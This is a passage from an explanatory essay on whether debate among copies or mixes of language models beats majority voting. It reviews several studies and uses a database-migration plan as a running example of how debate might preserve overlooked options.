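For example, a copy with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.60, in the right answer. It then reads one answer from an identical copy. With probability 0.6 that answer is right and the belief rises to 4/6, or 0.667. With probability 0.4 it is wrong and the belief falls to 3/6, or 0.50. The average belief after reading the answer is $0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.60$, the same as before.

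Voting does better because it combines independent answers. If five copies with these counts answer separately, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If all five then read all the answers, update their counts and answer again, the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. Each copy is as accurate as before, but a few unlucky first answers may have pushed all five toward the same mistake. Their errors are now more correlated, so the vote corrects fewer of them.

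In the experiments, individual copies' accuracy often changed little between rounds, as the theoretical model predicts. On a test of choosing how a passage continues, Qwen's copies scored 79.0% in the first round and 78.7% in the fifth, but on formal logic they fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The theoretical model is a useful approximation, but exchanging answers sometimes makes them worse on average.

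### When an argument counts for more than a vote

The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. That holds when identical copies all read one another, but it can fail when they read only their neighbours. Choi and colleagues give the example of three copies in a line, where the middle one reads more answers than those at the ends.

A bigger simplification is that the model counts answers without weighing the arguments for them. If one copy notices that the new host has never carried a full Monday's traffic, its answer counts no more than one that merely repeats that Sunday is quiet.

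Hu and colleagues proposed a rival model in 2025 in which arguments can carry different weights. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes both models. In Hu and colleagues' model, an unobserved concept underlies the answers, such as the real reason a rehearsal failed. Agents use Bayes' theorem to update their belief in each concept, with the question and one another's answers as evidence.

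Suppose a right and a wrong explanation start out equally likely. Two copies give answers that are each 1.5 times as likely under the wrong explanation, and a third reports an observation that is ten times as likely under the right one. The odds are then $10/1.5^2$, or about 4.4 to 1, in favour of the right explanation (a probability of 82%), although a vote would have rejected it two to one.

Debate in this model works better than a vote under certain conditions. One is that at least one first answer fits the truth better than it fits any other concept (Yoa and colleagues call this a correct seed). Another is that the answers are independent of one another once the concept is fixed. Copies of one model may well violate the second condition, because a shared error about the new host's capacity would affect all their answers. They violate the first whenever none of them produces the right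 idea.

The two models therefore differ in how a group chooses among answers, but neither accounts for where a new answer would come from. Choi and colleagues assume a fixed set of possible answers, and Hu and colleagues assume that somebody has already given a good one. If no copy proposes a staged move, a debate can't strengthen the case for it.

Copies often reach a right answer and then abandon it during debate. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning a right answer, the average accuracy of Qwen's five-round debates rose from about 71% to 83%. Nobody has such a key in practice, so they also tried making copies stay with the majority or sometimes join it. Two-round debates then reached about 76%, still just below a plain vote.

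Yoa and colleagues propose debating only when it is likely to help. One copy, the leader, answers alone. If the probabilities of the tokens in its answer suggest that it is unsure, it consults others one at a time. The method uses only about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer. Low confidence is the wrong trigger for finding a missing option, though, because an agent that is confident in the Sunday switch would never consult the others.

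### Protecting disagreement

If debates fail because the copies are too alike, more varied first answers should help. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten answers and then chose five for the debate, preferring answers that differed. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

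The final results improved much less. On common-sense questions, Qwen's debates scored 83.6%, compared with 80.8% for a majority vote. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the debates scored 74.3%, compared with 76.4% for the vote, and on graduate-level science questions the two were almost equal. The right answer was often available, but the debate didn't select it. The natural variety of the first answers barely predicted whether a debate would help, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

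Zhu and colleagues then had each copy rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. They used reinforcement learning to reward high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones. The training also rewarded copies for reaching the right answer after reading the others' scores.

In theory, this can make the average belief in the right answer rise or fall during a debate. For example, if right answers come with enough confidence to add 2 to a count and wrong ones add 1, the belief of the copy with counts of 3 and 2 becomes 5/7 with probability 0.6 or 3/6 with probability 0.4. The average rises to 0.63 instead of staying at 0.60. If wrong answers are the more confident ones and add 2 while right ones add 1, the average falls to 0.57.

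With varied first answers and trained confidence, Llama scored 35.2% on the graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.0% for a majority vote. But the vote took less compute and used a model without the extra training. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama to find the right answer from the others' answers, without rewarding accurate confidence, it scored 35.0%. Nearly all the improvement on that test therefore seems to come from this training and the varied answers. Confidence made more difference elsewhere, especially for Qwen.

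The training also requires known correct answers. Without them, an agent may be most confident in the most familiar plan. Giving confident plans more weight would then make the agents even less likely to keep a staged move.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, preserve disagreement during the debate. After each round, another model instance chooses the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority, and only those go to the next round. If two copies answer A and one answers B, the copies that chose A read B without having to read A again, while the copy that chose B still reads everything. The chosen answers are passed on word for word rather than as a summary, which might blur the minority view.

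The debating copies also see the last majority answer and a measure of how uncertain each answer was. Across six benchmarks, the full method beat a majority vote by an average of 1.1 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and the smallest model gained most. For three of the four models, showing copies the last majority answer without the filter did worse than a majority vote. The filter therefore probably contributes something, although the method changes several things at once.

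The filter is easy to adapt to plans. If nine conversations produce copying plans and one produces a staged move, the filter could pass the staged plan to each of the nine instead of the other eight copying plans. The engineer would need to set the filter to compare mechanisms rather than tools.

### Different models at the same cost

A debate produces more text than a vote among its first-round answers, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng made this comparison with 23 small and medium-sized open models from eleven developer families, in more than 5,500 runs. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, while the vote used nine independent answers from the same model.

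| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate did better than a single answer wherever there was room for improvement, but no better than the vote. It also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because each copy reread the others' answers. Nearly all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange.

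Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. The record of a debate grows each round, and with models that reason at length it sometimes filled the context window. The copies then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points before this was corrected, and the gap was 0.06 points afterward. An agent that passes several long plans back and forth could hit the same limit.

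The researchers then gave the copies different temperatures, which made almost no difference to accuracy. Giving them personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, made them less accurate. The worst teams had three nearly identical personas and scored 7.3 points lower on common-sense questions than a debate without personas. Teams with more varied personas still lost accuracy, but less, so adopting a persona at all seems to be what hurts small models.

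That is a reason for caution about asking an agent to plan as a customer support manager. But a support manager's role brings up facts that matter to the migration, unlike a Zen master's role in an arithmetic problem. When Choi and colleagues gave copies roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, the best debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. The penalty in Ferreira and colleagues' tests was also smaller for stronger models.

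#### Mixed teams

Mixing different models is the most promising way to vary a team, because the models differ in training as well as prompts. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) notes that some papers credit most of their improvement to this mixing. But when Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three different models debate, the teams scored 1.04 points lower on average than a vote among nine answers from the same three models. The gap was similar, at 0.93 points, in a repeat with different questions. Teams of four different models scored roughly the same as votes among answers from the same four models.

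When the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed teams of different models corrected the mistake 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. A model that debates copies of itself is less likely to have a debater on the team that resists the shared error. On these tests, however, collecting more answers from the same mixed team and taking a vote worked at least as well as debate.

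The models' strength mattered much more than how different they were. Teams of strong models averaged 93.7% and teams of weak ones 75.6%, and including more model families gave no further benefit. Some teams of weaker models beat their best member by ten points or more, and a vote did this even more often. But the best member gave only one answer in this comparison, not nine, so the result doesn't show that an engineer with one strong model should add weaker ones.

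Majority voting can discard a correct answer even when the models are different. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The outvoted model was right in 25.5% of those splits. Majority voting scored 74.3% overall, and always choosing the correct side of a split would have raised that to 84.3%.

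Having a language model read the debate and overrule the majority made the results worse. He and colleagues got better results from a small statistical program that looked for patterns such as a dissenter who kept bringing up new evidence. When the program overruled the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. Some of the patterns came from a language model's assessment of the arguments. The program also needed hundreds of past debates with known answers to learn from. An engineer planning one migration has no record of similar debates and doesn't know which plans would have worked.

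### A debate inside one model

The best argument for using a single model may be that its reasoning already contains a debate. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models improve by simulating an exchange between different perspectives, which they call a society of thought. If so, adding an outside team would be unnecessary, or at least less useful than it seems.

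Researchers collected the written reasoning traces of several models on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count where the reasoning moved to a different viewpoint or approach, and where viewpoints conflicted. After controlling for the problem and the length of the reasoning, they found that the share of traces with a shift of perspective was 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the share was 38 points higher than for its ordinary counterpart, and the share with conflicting viewpoints was 29 points higher.

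Those counts only show that better reasoners write in a more conversational way. To test for cause and effect, Kim and colleagues changed the internal activity of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it solved puzzles. They adjusted a pattern that was active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Each puzzle gave a set of numbers to combine into a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times4$. Accuracy was 27.1% without any change, 54.8% when they strengthened the pattern, and 23.8% when they suppressed it.

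The stronger pattern also produced more shifts and conflicts, which fits the idea of an internal society. But it also made the model check its work and abandon failing attempts more often. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gain is that surprise prompts a model to recheck its work, much as adding the word "Wait" helped models notice errors in Tsui's experiments.

Kim and colleagues also trained small models on the same puzzles. When they rewarded only correct answers in the proper format, questions and conflicts still became more common. In a further test, before reinforcement learning, they trained some models on dialogues between several characters and others on single-voice solutions to the same problems, all with correct answers. Early in reinforcement learning, a Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38%, compared with 28% for one trained on single-voice solutions.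 Later in reinforcement learning, a Llama model trained on dialogues reached 40%, compared with about 18% for its single-voice counterpart.

A Qwen model that had seen no dialogues eventually caught up with the one that had, so the dialogues helped that model learn faster but did not clearly let it solve more problems in the end. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that one model can usefully challenge its own reasoning without a second model.

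### Several voices and several options

A model could reason in many voices and still consider only one plan. If the plan is to switch databases on Sunday, a database engineer might ask how long the outage will last, a support manager might ask who will answer the phones, and an accountant might ask what the overtime will cost. The effective number of mechanisms is still 1, because all three are discussing the same switch. It would be 3 if a single voice listed a Sunday switch, a staged move and a period of running both databases.

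Only some of the perspectives in Kim and colleagues' examples propose alternatives. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge model identified seven perspectives. One suggested new wordings, while another objected to additions that changed the meaning. The objection is useful, but it doesn't provide another version of the sentence. Kim and colleagues also count any change of idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach as a shift, so a shift doesn't always introduce a new option.

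In the number puzzle, trying a different approach usually produces a new option, because each new combination of numbers is a separate attempt. The model can also check immediately whether the result equals the target. In a migration, however, an agent may sound as though it has changed its approach when it has only changed the copying tool, and it can't confirm by calculation that a staged move is better.

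One way to settle the question would be to label every plan mentioned in the reasoning behind many plans by mechanism, then compare the effective number of mechanisms with and without the surprise pattern. A larger number with the pattern would be much stronger evidence than a larger number of voices. It would also help to record when each mechanism appears, because Kang and colleagues found that models usually confirm an answer once they have reached it. An alternative raised after the first complete plan may therefore have little chance.

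### Debating plans with no right answer

Most of the evidence on debate comes from questions with one right answer. Most of the papers Tillmann reviewed define problem-solving as giving an answer that researchers can check against a benchmark's answer key. *The Confident Liar* (2026) notes that most earlier work scores only the final answer, not the quality of the arguments.

Some protocols rule out new options. In *iMAD* (2025), the debater who argues against an answer must choose its alternative "strictly from" a list in the prompt. That makes sense for a multiple-choice test, but for the database, somebody would first have to put the staged move on the list, which is the step the agent missed.

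The closest experiments to open-ended planning have mixed results. Choi and colleagues had copies of Qwen debate summaries of 30 news articles, and the best summary in each round matched the reference about as well as before. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, a panel of judges checked the claims in biographies of computer scientists. Of the claims it could verify, 55.6% were accurate after a debate, compared with 54.6% for one biography and 64.6% for nine independent biographies pooled. The pooled biographies' advantage probably comes from how the researchers combined the claims, since each independent biography should be about as accurate as one written alone. That makes the 64.6% figure an unfair comparison for someone who wants a single text.

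Debate may be more useful for judging open-ended work than for producing it. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes ChatEval, in which model instances with different roles discuss the quality of an answer. Its scores correlated with people's judgements roughly 10% to 16% better than a single instance's scores did. An agent that had planned both a staged move and the Sunday switch could use such a panel to compare them.

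None of these experiments measures how many workable mechanisms a group has before and after it debates, as a test for planning would need to. A vote would also be the wrong standard for that test, because it would return only the most common mechanism.

Suppose each of ten independent conversations has a 10% chance of proposing something other than copying everything and switching. The chance that at least one does is 65%. A filter like the one in *Hear Both Sides* could then show that plan to the other nine copies. In the remaining 35%, all ten would propose copying, and the debate could produce an alternative only if reading the others' plans gave some copy a new idea.

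The usual debate instructions encourage agreement. Choi and colleagues' prompt, for example, tells each copy to use the others' opinions as advice when revising its answer. An engineer could instead ask each copy to name an assumption that all the plans share and propose a workable plan that doesn't need it. The copies would still have the same weights, but they would read one another's plans to find what was missing rather than to choose among them.
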